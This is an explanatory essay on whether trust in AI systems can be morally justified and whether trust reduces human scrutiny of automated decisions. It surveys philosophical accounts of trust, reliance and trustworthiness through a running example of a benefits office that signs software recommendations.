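# Whether trust in AI systems can be morally justified, and whether it reduces scrutiny of automated decisions

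## What trust, reliance and scrutiny mean

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI), including the confidence people have in software that classifies, predicts or recommends, and what they do or leave undone because of that confidence. Research on the subject predates present-day AI, and much of the early work dealt with autopilots, ships and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of that research by Lee and See, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for a day and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. It also mentions paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

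Trust in AI systems raises a moral question and an empirical one. The moral question is whether people may trust an AI system, and on what conditions, especially when its mistakes harm someone else. The empirical question is whether people, software developers and public bodies check automated decisions less as their trust grows, and whether education can correct this. The empirical answer affects the moral one. If an official who trusts a system still checks its decisions as carefully as before, even misplaced trust does little damage, because she will probably catch the mistake. Her trust is harder to excuse if it leads her to stop checking, especially if the person harmed had no say in the matter.

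### A benefits office

An imaginary benefits office will serve as a running example. People who have lost a job or are too ill to work apply for money by sending a form with evidence, such as payslips or a doctor's letter. Software processes each file and recommends granting or refusing the claim. An official sees the recommendation on her screen and signs the decision, with or without opening the file.

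The official signs an automated decision, which is a decision that software makes about a person or that a human makes by acting on the software's recommendation. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Because the official can refuse to sign, the office also has human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can review, correct or stop what an automated system does.

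Scrutiny is any act that could reveal an error in an output or a decision. The official scrutinises a claim when she compares the recommendation with the payslips. An auditor scrutinises decisions by reworking closed cases, and a tribunal does so by hearing appeals. If the official signs without opening the file, the office still has human oversight, but nobody has scrutinised the claim, and the signed form looks the same as it would if she had checked.

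When an official decides a claim without reading every page, the office clears its queue at lower cost, she gets through her day's work, and a claimant with a sound case has money for the rent sooner. But a wrong refusal mostly harms the claimant. He loses income he had a right to, and it is largely up to him to notice the mistake and appeal, just when he is least able to. A wrong grant costs the public money, and it can also hurt the claimant if the office later demands repayment. The official who chooses how closely to look therefore bears little of the harm that a careless decision causes.

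### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, whatever one feels about it. Someone who copies a total from a calculator into a tax return relies on the calculator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, many philosophers follow Richard Holton's view that relying on an event only requires planning on it, which a person can do despite having doubts.

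Trust seems to involve more than reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described people who trust as open to being "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his routine and not on any goodwill towards them. Similarly, if the shelf gives way, the owner of the vase has reason to be disappointed, but a feeling of betrayal would be out of place. Katherine Hawley argued this in a case retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

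Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the expectation of goodwill. People who trust someone accept that he could harm them, but do not expect the ill will or indifference that would lead him to do so. She imagined shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop. They may have no choice but to keep relying on the shop for food. They can also rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They may trust the shopkeeper as well as rely on him, if they think he would not want his customers to come to harm.

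In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Rowland Stout complains that most later writers have ignored the words "let down" and kept only the betrayal. He thinks a breach of trust is a betrayal only where the parties share a commitment to loyalty, as friends or political allies do. "Let down" suits the benefits office better. A claimant whose file nobody opened might not speak of betrayal, but he can fairly say that the office let him down, though he could not say that of a shelf he relied on.

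Hawley thought that commitment, rather than goodwill, separates trust from reliance. She imagines a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and another who eats the leftovers. The second relies on the first, who has promised nothing. Suppose instead that they enjoy eating together and discuss the next day's lunch in advance. If the food then fails to appear, the hungry colleague can expect an apology. On this account, a claimant can trust an official who feels nothing for him, as long as she has taken on the duty to decide his claim properly. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the dispute over whether software can have goodwill or commitments, and so whether people can trust it or only rely on it.

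Whether trust reduces scrutiny can be studied before that debate is settled. For this purpose, trust can mean confidence in someone or something that leaves the truster open to harm if it is misplaced. Lee and See define it similarly, as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

### Attitude, behaviour and property

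Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that make the trusted party deserve trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review of work on programmers who use AI, reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is distinct from trustworthiness and that both depend on the task. The official may fully trust the software's arithmetic but have no trust in its handling of a doctor's letter.

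Baier gave trust a similar form, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Her model was a person who leaves something she cares about in another's keeping. The benefits office fits this form awkwardly, because the official entrusts the software with the claimant's income. This adds the claimant as a fourth party, and he may not know that he is involved.

People can rely on a system they do not trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, note that someone may have a low opinion of a system and still have to use it. An official whose manager counts signatures is in that position. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about sources of help with their studies. The students doubted the AI's accuracy but used it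 because it was available at night and nobody would judge their questions. They thought well of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them, for fear of looking incompetent. The interviews are good evidence that people can rely on a source they distrust and avoid one they trust. They are very little evidence of how often this happens, because the sample was small and from one field, and the researchers had only the students' own accounts of what they did outside the interview.

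Trust without reliance is also possible, though philosophers agree less about it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance, which would seem to exclude such a case. Kelsall rejects that view in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024). If trust is only the attitude, the case presents no difficulty, because an official can have confidence in the software even when the server is down.

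People can strongly trust something untrustworthy, or fail to trust something trustworthy. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the examples of a patient who trusts a charlatan because of aggressive advertising and another who distrusts a competent doctor out of racial prejudice. It also describes a patient who trusts a sound AI system merely because it is convenient, and gets good advice. The article still classes this trust as misplaced, because a patient who trusts for convenience is likely to trust a bad system too. An official who signs everything without reading it is in the same position. Her decisions look as good as a careful colleague's as long as the software happens to be right.

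Each of the three therefore needs its own evidence. A questionnaire can record the official's attitude, and a log can record which recommendations she accepted, but someone has to compare the software's outputs with the correct decisions to learn whether it deserved her confidence. Accepted recommendations don't always show reliance because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, the person and the system may have reached the same answer separately. Cases where the person should disagree with the system are more informative. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs on the task.

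### Why trust must not mean "not checking"

Some definitions of trust would settle, without any evidence, whether trust reduces scrutiny. Checking up on someone can look like no longer trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who trusts another to drive straight home after work but secretly follows the car the whole way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, perhaps past some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts him.

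If "trust" partly means leaving things unchecked, then trust reduces scrutiny by definition, and no experiment could find otherwise. Defining trust as behaviour, as some of the researchers whom Lee and See reviewed did, creates a similar problem. Stout defends a version of this definition. He takes trust to belong first to how people act and only secondarily to their state of mind, so Jesus could trust Judas through his own conduct while presumably knowing what Judas would do. This may be the right account of betrayal, but it is poorly suited to testing whether confidence changes conduct, because the definition already includes much of the conduct. If trust is an attitude, an official can think highly of the software and still open every file, because the rules require it or because she knows who suffers if she does not.

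Some precautions leave trust intact even on the stricter view. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance still trusts the teenager. A right of appeal can similarly limit the damage from a wrong refusal without implying that anyone suspects the official who signed it.

### Who trusts, and what they trust

"Trust in AI" also covers trust by people with different things at stake. A user who consults a system about his own affairs mostly risks his own interests, while an official or a programmer mostly risks other people's.

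| Who trusts | In the example | What they can check | Who mainly pays if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An applicant who asks a chatbot how to fill in the form | The answer, against the office's published guidance | The applicant |
| Reviewing official | The official who signs | The file behind each recommendation | The claimant |
| Decision subject | The claimant | The reasons in his letter, and the decision itself by appealing | The claimant |
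| Developer | A programmer who builds the office's software with the help of an AI assistant | The code and its tests | Every claimant whose case the faulty code affects |
| The public | Voters and taxpayers | Published audits and court rulings | Claimants and taxpayers |

What these people trust varies too. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) draws a comparison with medicine, where a patient who takes a prescribed drug trusts the doctor's judgment, the companies that produced the drug, and the systems of care and control around them both. In the benefits office, the corresponding parties are the software, the firm that made it, and the institutions that check it, such as an auditor or a tribunal. A claimant may trust one of these but not another, for example by thinking the software crude but still expecting the tribunal to correct its mistakes.

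Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so the software and its maker are hard to separate completely. The institution that checks the software matters most to people who cannot judge it themselves. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* allows that a patient who cannot assess a system may rely on a regulator's approval instead. Claimants and the public are usually in the same position, and their confidence is then only as justified as the checking behind it. If the office has cut back its reviews because the supplier seems dependable, and the supplier assumes that officials will catch what its tests miss, claimants are trusting a check that neither carries out.

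### The chain from belief to checking and back

The official starts with a belief about the system, which she may have formed from the supplier's training day, from colleagues or from her own past cases. That belief influences whether she opens the file to check it or signs without opening it. Her choice determines which errors she finds. She then revises her belief based on what she did or didn't find, and takes the revised belief to the next claim.

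Lee and See place trust between a person's beliefs about a system and the intention to rely on it, which in turn precedes behaviour. No step in this sequence automatically leads to the next. They list other influences on the intention or the behaviour that follows, including workload, self-confidence and lack of time. An official who loses faith in the software may still sign decisions just as quickly because the queue is long.

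They also describe the chain as a closed loop. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they learn little about it and have little occasion to change their minds. People who trust it highly may monitor it less often, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. In the benefits office, a wrong refusal that the official signs unread looks the same on her screen as a right one. She will hear of the mistake only if the claimant appeals and somebody tells her the result. A claimant who receives money by mistake has little reason to complain. In both cases the software seems to her to have been right, which gives her another reason not to check the next file.

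## Whether an AI system is the kind of thing that can be trusted

If trust is only confidence that leaves a person open to harm, the official can trust her software much as she trusts a lock. Many philosophers think trust requires more, and some conclude that nobody can trust a machine. The dispute reached policy in 2019, when an expert group of the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Ryan (2020) writes in *In AI We Trust* that the group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, the people and organisations that design and use it, and the social and technical systems around it. Ryan accepts trust in people and organisations but objects to including the technology.

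The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, himself a member of the group, also objected. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" on the grounds that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces objections of this kind to the premise that trust requires some human quality that technologies lack. But people also say they trust courts, hospitals and guide dogs, so anyone defending the premise needs to explain what this quality is.

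### Goodwill and blame

According to Ryan, a person who trusts someone to do something is confident that he will do it, believes he is competent, and is vulnerable to what he does. Philosophers disagree about what else she must expect. On the rational account, she predicts his behaviour from the evidence, and his motives do not matter. On the affective account, which goes back to Baier, she expects him to act out of goodwill and to be moved by the thought that she is counting on him. On the normative account, she expects him to do what he ought to do, and others can blame him if he does not.

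His argument against trust in AI then runs as follows:

1. Predicting that a party will perform well is only reliance. Trust also requires the party to have goodwill or a moral commitment.
2. A party can have goodwill only if it can feel something about those who depend on it, and it can have a moral commitment only if others can hold it responsible.
3. Present AI systems feel nothing, and nobody can hold them responsible.
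4. So people can rely on present AI systems but cannot trust them.

The dispute is mostly about whether prediction is enough for trust. Hardly anyone in it thinks that the benefits software has feelings. Ryan borrows a case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict good treatment and rely on it, but they don't trust him, so if he treated them badly he would disappoint them without betraying them. Ryan also follows Onora O'Neill in pointing out that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their word before, so trust can go well beyond what someone's record supports.

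These cases are good evidence that trust between people differs from prediction, but they do not establish that goodwill or commitment is always what distinguishes them. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives counterexamples to each account. A child in danger trusts a parent without weighing up the parent's abilities, which the rational account cannot easily explain. Colleagues may trust one another's competence with little thought of affection or duty, which is difficult for the other two accounts to explain. Ferrario thinks the dispute persists partly because philosophers have no agreed definition of trust between people to apply to machines. Anyone who applies a particular definition needs to justify that choice. Ryan could reply that trust takes different forms and that software does not meet the requirements of any of them, but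 he would have to show this for each form.

### Whether trust makes a difference to the trusted party

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Pepijn Al (2023) asks what trust is for. He draws on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who explain trust by the vulnerabilities it helps people overcome. Most people need others' help to get what they want, so others can let them down. Telling a friend "I'm counting on you" gives her an extra reason to keep a secret, which makes her less likely to tell. Trust can do this only if the trusted party can respond to it.

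Al's article summary, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, contrasts trusting a friend with trusting a car. Expecting a car not to break down does not make a breakdown less likely, and YouTube's recommendations do not improve because a viewer trusts them. Al concludes that people should place their trust in those who develop and use AI systems, who can respond to it.

Al's argument accounts for trust in courts and guide dogs better than Metzinger's does, because a dog can respond to its owner's trust, and an institution such as a hospital can respond through its staff. Al also accepts that some people feel trust towards a machine, and explains why that attitude is out of place. But he has to say that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to patients' trust is not trustworthy, even if its care is perfect, and many patients would disagree.

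Another difficulty is that an official in the benefits office owes all claimants the same attention, so taking more care over those who trusted her would be unfair to those who were suspicious. Al could answer that she should respond to the public's trust in the office as a whole, but that is quite different from one friend counting on another.

The other premise, that AI systems cannot respond to trust, clearly holds for the benefits software, which processes payslips and letters and receives no input about how the official feels about it. The premise is less clear for chatbots, because their answers depend on the words a user types, so "I'm relying on you for this" may change the answer. But for Jones, a trustworthy person treats the fact that others count on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do, and a chatbot need not act on any reason when its answer changes with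 the wording. It is not obvious that dogs act on reasons in this sense, though, and Al accepts that dogs can be trusted.

Al and Ryan limit their claims to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and gives advice about a tax return doesn't fit that description well. Their conclusion may still hold for such a chatbot, but showing this would require a separate argument about what it can do.

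### Trustworthiness as doing what a thing is for

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that the goodwill view ties trustworthiness too closely to human traits. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no. They do not drop the question when reminded that the car has no will.

Hawley's commitment view might be easier to extend to machines if software counts as committed to whatever its designers meant it to do. Simion and Kelp object with the example of a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. Because the system works exactly as designed, it keeps all its commitments, so the view implies that it is as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours, which they consider plainly wrong.

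On their own account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier creatures alive, which helps explain why there are still hearts. Knives have the function of cutting for both reasons. If the two sources conflict, the function that comes from the history of success takes priority. Cancer detectors stay in use because they find tumours, so the faulty one falls short of its obligations.

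The account can also explain why official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI include some properties and not others. Simion and Kelp suggest that a credit-scoring system should be explainable, because a person whose mortgage application fails needs to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not need to be as explainable to patients, since they would understand little of the explanation.

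This is more than reliability in the everyday sense. Benefits software that refused every handwritten application would do so with perfect reliability but fail at its purpose. Ryan could accept that and call it reliability at the right task. "Obligation" also has a weaker meaning here than in his argument. A heart that beats irregularly breaches the norms for hearts but does not wrong anybody, and Simion and Kelp do not show that software could wrong a claimant.

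Their appeal to history faces a more serious objection. Suppose offices keep buying a program because it saves money by refusing sound claims. Those savings would help explain why the program still exists, so refusing sound claims might count as part of its function. The examples of hearts and knives do not answer this objection, because the person who has the heart or uses the knife also benefits from it. For software that one party buys and uses on another, the account needs a reason to put the claimant's benefit first.

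### Trusting ropes, and trusting the people behind a tool

Nguyen's account in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* allows for trust in many things besides AI systems. He argues that, in one sense of the word, trusting something means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker who tests the ground before each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it. He trusts it when he walks along a firm path thinking about other things.

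Ryan holds that objects can disappoint people but cannot betray them. Nguyen answers with the examples of earthquake survivors who write that they no longer trust the ground, and climbers who feel something much sharper than disappointment when their rope fails. He suggests that trust lets people make outside things part of their own thinking and acting. When such a thing fails, the feeling resembles being betrayed by one's own memory or shaking hands.

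Sanford Goldberg has suggested that anger at a faulty device is aimed at its makers. Nguyen thinks this explanation is incomplete. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to it, which she cannot learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that the people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work.

Nguyen's disagreement with Ryan is narrower than it looks, because he does not think that objects deserve moral criticism, and he offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust between people. His account implies that if the official has come to use the software as she uses her memory, its mistake becomes a lapse in her own judgement. She is then responsible for it in the way people are usually responsible for forgetting an appointment.

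A doctoral thesis from Tübingen, *Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025), bases trust on moral responsibility, as Ryan does, but still allows trust in AI. It treats an AI system as a socio-technical tool with people behind it, so the system's trustworthiness depends on what it can do and on how those people describe its abilities. Suppose a supplier has tested its software only on typed letters but tells the benefits office that it reads handwriting well. On this view, that claim makes the system less trustworthy, even though it doesn't change the code.

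In a related proposal, Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argue that people can trust networks made up of humans and artificial agents. Ryan replies that eBay's users rely on its algorithms and trust only the company or the people in it. Similarly, an airline passenger who gets poor service may resent the airline without resenting any particular member of staff. Trust in an organisation therefore does not automatically extend to each of its parts. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to trust an algorithm because it belongs to a trustworthy network. It is weaker against the thesis, which already counts the conduct of the people involved towards the system's trustworthiness. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the "AI system".

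### Whether reliability would be enough

Ryan wants the field to drop "trustworthy AI" and aim for "reliable AI". Some philosophers who agree with him go further and argue that moral trustworthiness would be of no use in software even if engineers could build it. If a person of perfect conscience did the software's job, the official who received the recommendations would still have to work out which were wrong, because a good conscience does not tell anyone how to read an ambiguous payslip. According to this argument, good character helps most when there is no track record, as on a new colleague's first day, but software that developers have tested on cases with known answers has one. It is therefore enough, on this view, for the software to explain each recommendation and report how reliable it is.

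That would help the official, who could open the files with the lowest scores. It would help the claimant much less, because he never sees the score and has no say in whether the office relies on the software.

Accuracy can also hide unfairness. A skin cancer detector may be accurate overall but less accurate on dark skin. Defenders of the phrase "trustworthy AI" want it to cover fairness, openness and human control as well as accuracy. Some propose a separate concept of trust for machines that replaces goodwill with these requirements. This is coherent, but regulators could get the same protection by asking for reliable and fair systems. Using the word "trust" for both people and machines also causes confusion. IZEW, the University of Tübingen's ethics centre, complains that AI guidelines lump together trust in people, in institutions and in technology.

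In *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, Donatella Donati (2025) also seeks a middle position. She rejects both the view that all trust in autonomous agents is misplaced and the idea of applying the standards of "genuine" trust to them. She holds that dealing with such systems is morally more complex than relying on inanimate objects. The benefits software partly supports her view because, unlike a ladder, it sorts people into those who get money and those who do not. But the sorting matters morally because an office acts on it, so the complexity could lie in how the office uses the software.

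Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, thinks the debate has overlooked a drawback of limiting trust to people. If only agents can be trusted, only agents can be distrusted. A claimant who says he distrusts the software would be making the same mistake as an official who says she trusts it. He could call the software unreliable instead, but he would need evidence of its performance, which he rarely has. His distrust may rest on something he does know, such as that the office bought the software to cut spending. Ryan would presumably answer that the claimant should distrust the office.

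### Who has wronged the claimant

Suppose that the software misreads a doctor's letter and recommends a refusal, the official signs without opening the file, and the claimant cannot pay his rent. Ryan and Al both deny that the software itself has wronged him, as it might have if it could be trusted in the full moral sense. Al thinks it makes no sense to blame Google Maps for a wrong turning, because blaming it means expecting something it cannot do and will not change how it plans the next route. Blame can change what developers and users do. Ryan likewise attributes the breach of trust to the people who failed to put adequate procedures in place.

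It is harder to say who has wronged the claimant if everyone took reasonable care. Andreas Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies already have a duty to make sure their products do no harm, and that making a product more autonomous does not excuse them. He would welcome it if this made them more cautious. His reply is convincing as an argument about compensation, because a company can owe money for a defective product without having been careless. It is weaker as an argument about blame, because a supplier that tested its software thoroughly might owe the claimant his lost income without having betrayed him.

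Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy will help people escape responsibility. He imagines a car manufacturer that denies responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. This is a prediction about how companies and the public would use the word, and he supports it with argument and imagined cases, not evidence that the word has had this effect. People can call a brake trustworthy and still sue its manufacturer when it fails. As Ryan notes, the European guidelines call for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability. The official, her manager and the supplier could also blame one another if they spoke of "reliance" instead. The supplier, for example, could tell the benefits office that the office had relied on the software at its own risk.

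### What is left if nobody says "trust"

Describing the benefits office without the word "trust" helps show how much of this dispute is verbal. The software has no goodwill, but it can do its job well or badly. The official may stop questioning it, and the people who build and use it can answer for the harm it does. Ryan, Simion and Kelp, and Nguyen could accept all of this and still disagree about which parts deserve to be called trust or trustworthiness. That disagreement is largely verbal. Whether the choice of word changes anyone's behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

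Al's claim about responsiveness concerns what AI systems can do, not just what words mean, so a new kind of system could make it false. The problem of whom to blame when everybody has been careful also remains, whatever vocabulary we use.

*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* defends the view that AI systems can be relied on but not trusted, and raises the concern that they may damage relationships of trust in medicine. A claimant could have a similar complaint when software takes over from an official. He used to deal with someone who owed him a proper decision and whom he could reproach if she did not give him one. Now software produces the decision and she signs it unread. If Ryan and Al are right, more accurate software will not give him back what he had with the official. Someone who thinks trustworthiness is a matter of fulfilling a function could reply that he has lost nothing the office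 owed him, as long as the decisions are right and somebody corrects the wrong ones.

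## When trusting an AI system is morally justified

The official acts on her confidence in the software, whether or not "trust" is the right word for it, and she may be right or wrong to do so. It is easy to confuse whether what she knows about the software supports her confidence, whether she is better off signing without opening the file, and whether doing so is morally permissible given that the claimant bears most of the risk.

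In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research mainly address whether people have good evidence for their trust. They count a person's trust as justified if her evidence gives her good reason to believe that the assistant deserves it. Good evidence can mislead, so her trust can be justified in this sense even if the assistant does not deserve it.

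Having good reason to believe something is not always enough to justify acting on it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clinician who has good reason to believe, from an algorithm's diagnosis, that a patient has cancer. She may still not be justified in giving chemotherapy, because that decision also depends on moral considerations, such as what the patient wants.

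### Bearing a risk and imposing one

Suppose that one in fifty of the software's recommended refusals is wrong, and that an official who spends fifteen minutes on the file always finds the mistake. Her evidence supports her confidence in any single refusal, which has a 98 per cent chance of being right. Signing without reading the file also saves her fifteen minutes, and mistakes rarely have consequences for her. But for every fifty refusals she signs this way, she saves twelve and a half hours and one claimant loses income he had a right to, perhaps for months.

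Let *c* be the burden that checking places on her, *p* the chance that the refusal is wrong, and *h* the harm that a wrong refusal does to her. If she considers only her own interests, she should check only if *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. This comparison leaves out the claimant's loss. Once it is included, twelve and a half hours of office work seems a small amount of work to keep someone in his home.

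If only one refusal in 5,000 is wrong, finding it takes 1,250 hours. Even someone who gives the claimant's loss its full weight might think the official should spend her time on something else. The claimant could still object that nobody asked him whether he accepted the risk. He is unlike a person gambling with her own money, who has agreed to the possible loss and keeps any winnings. He also cannot take his claim to a rival office.

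A defender of the office could answer that people often impose risks on one another. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and officials who read every page also make mistakes. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid both driving and human review. Claimants as a group also gain from quick decisions. This is a good argument against banning the software, but the comparison with driving also supports placing some conditions on its use. Pedestrians put up with traffic partly because most of them benefit from it, and because drivers need licences and insurance.

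It also matters which claimants benefit. If the software makes most of its mistakes on handwritten letters, people whose doctors type their letters get faster decisions, while most of the errors fall on everyone else. A claimant might reasonably accept a small risk of error in return for a faster decision if that risk falls on everybody at random, but he has much less reason to accept it if it falls mainly on people like him.

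### Competence, and whose interests the system serves

Manzini and colleagues propose that justified trust in an AI assistant requires competence and alignment from both the assistant and its developer. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and be aligned with the user's values and interests. The developer must have the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to make it serve the user.

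Users can easily misjudge an AI system's competence. Marketing exaggerates what assistants can do, and chatbots tend to produce believable text even when it is nonsense. People may also ask for help with matters they know little about, such as their finances, where they are least able to spot a mistake. An update can change what the assistant does, so experience with an old version may mislead them. Evidence of competence therefore has to concern the current version and the specific task. A benefits office that has tested its software on payslips has learned little about how it handles doctors' letters.

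Competence alone does not morally justify trust in a system that serves someone else's interests. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, although its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) describes a more serious case, a weapon system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never takes account of civilians nearby. Soldiers could be wrong to use it even if they are right to expect it to hit its targets.

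Wood's example shows a gap in the alignment condition, because the people most at risk from the weapon are not its users. In the benefits office, the user is the official, and software that empties her queue may serve her interests perfectly. When a decision is about someone else, the condition must cover that person's interests too. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose interests and values an assistant should follow. Aligning the software with the claimant's wishes would not work either, because he may want money he is not entitled to. But he can fairly demand that the software apply the published rules, and that the office take a wrongful refusal at least as seriously as a wrongful payment.

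Since users can seldom check any of this themselves, Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers research ways to make the assistant safe, test it throughout development and monitor it after release. They study how people use it as well as what the underlying model can do.
- **Organisational practice.** The company publishes its commitments and sets up internal review bodies. It has teams independent of the builders test the assistant, and it makes claims precise enough for an outsider to prove false.
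- **Third-party governance.** Regulators, standards bodies and outside auditors check the company's own monitoring, hold it to account and give users a way to seek redress.

They argue that no level is enough on its own. Large models can behave in ways that nobody foresees until someone tries a new kind of input, so even good design leaves some uncertainty. They add that a company's commercial aims put pressure on its internal practices, citing the tobacco industry and Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Companies may also have legitimate reasons to keep some safety information secret. They all work for a large developer and, to their credit, tell users not to rely on a developer's word.

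The proposal only suggests where evidence might be found. Manzini and colleagues wrote before assistants of the kind they describe existed, and they did not test whether companies that take these measures build more trustworthy products. They accept that documentation is a signal of trustworthiness, not proof of it. A supplier could publish a charter and set up a review board without reducing the number of wrongful refusals.

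### Answering for errors, and contesting them

Even a competent system that serves the right people will sometimes be wrong, so the claimant also needs someone to answer for its errors. Manzini and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which the firm that develops a model cannot foresee every use of it, while the firm that builds a product on the model may have no access to its workings. In a benefits office, an official and her manager are also involved. Before anyone relies on the software, the office should decide who is responsible for finding out why it misread a letter and preventing it from happening again.

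Wood suggests thinking of the people who use AI systems as "handlers", like those who work with dogs. A handler answers for what the dog does, even though he cannot fully explain why it does it, and he is expected to know when it is likely to misbehave. The comparison suits a soldier with one machine and long training better than an official with a backlog of cases and software she did not choose. It would be unfair to hold her responsible as a handler unless her office gave her the time and training to learn where the software fails.

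The claimant also needs a way to contest the decision himself. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) collects several philosophers' arguments for this. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanations on informed self-advocacy, the ability to present one's interests to an institution, plan around its rules, and hold it to account for mistakes. A claimant who knows what counts as proof of illness can send the right letter and, if the office still refuses him, say where it went wrong. Lazar adds that those who use AI to exercise power over people need democratic legitimacy, which good results alone do not provide.

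These philosophers reject the view that only outcomes matter. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that courts should hear defendants even when the hearing is not needed to reach the right result. By the same reasoning, claimants would have a complaint if the office never let them speak, even if the software made no mistakes. On the view that only outcomes matter, they would have none. People who hold that view can still defend appeals in any real office, because real software makes mistakes and claimants are well placed to know about some of them.

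The information a claimant needs depends on what he disputes. If the office used a payslip from the wrong month, he only needs to know which payslip it used. If he accepts the facts but thinks the office drew the wrong conclusion from them, he needs its reasons. Buijsman thinks error rates and lists of data cannot replace those reasons.

Others doubt that a right to explanation is the answer. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from the software. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. A study of outcomes could show that the office refuses too many people with handwritten letters, which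 no single claimant could discover, but it would not tell any of them what to write in an appeal.

Buijsman would avoid the difficulty by requiring an explanation of the decision rather than of the software. People can use opaque AI for support as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. Buijsman therefore advises against systems that effectively make the decision and leave a person to check the output. In the benefits office, software might flag missing pages or conflicting dates, and the official would decide for reasons she could put in a letter. The office would save less time than it hoped to when it bought the software.

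### Reliability without explanation

Developers can train a program on thousands of labelled images until it detects skin cancer accurately, but nobody can follow how it reaches a particular result. Philosophers call such a program opaque, or a black box. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can still be justified in believing its results if the program is reliable.

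Durán and Pozzi argue in part that explanations help less than they seem to. The explanation of a black box often comes from a second program, which might produce a heat map of the areas that influenced the result. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that the second program represents the first one correctly. A third program could explain the second, but she would have the same doubt about the third. Durán and Pozzi call this a transparency regress. At some point people have to accept a program on other grounds, and if such grounds exist, people might as well use them to judge the diagnostic tool directly.

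The other grounds come from computational reliabilism, a theory on which an algorithm is reliable if it produces scientifically valid outputs more often than not. Durán and Pozzi group the signs of reliability under three headings: technical performance, including how well the developers tested the system; how the system builds on established science; and whether the relevant experts have examined and debated its results. Their example of such a debate is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers reported that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team behind the system then advised caution with those patients.

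Buijsman also reports a moral argument by London, who points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital chose a less accurate tool because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have needless tests. The argument assumes that hospitals must give up accuracy to get explanations. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two, so the argument may apply to fewer tools than London suggests.

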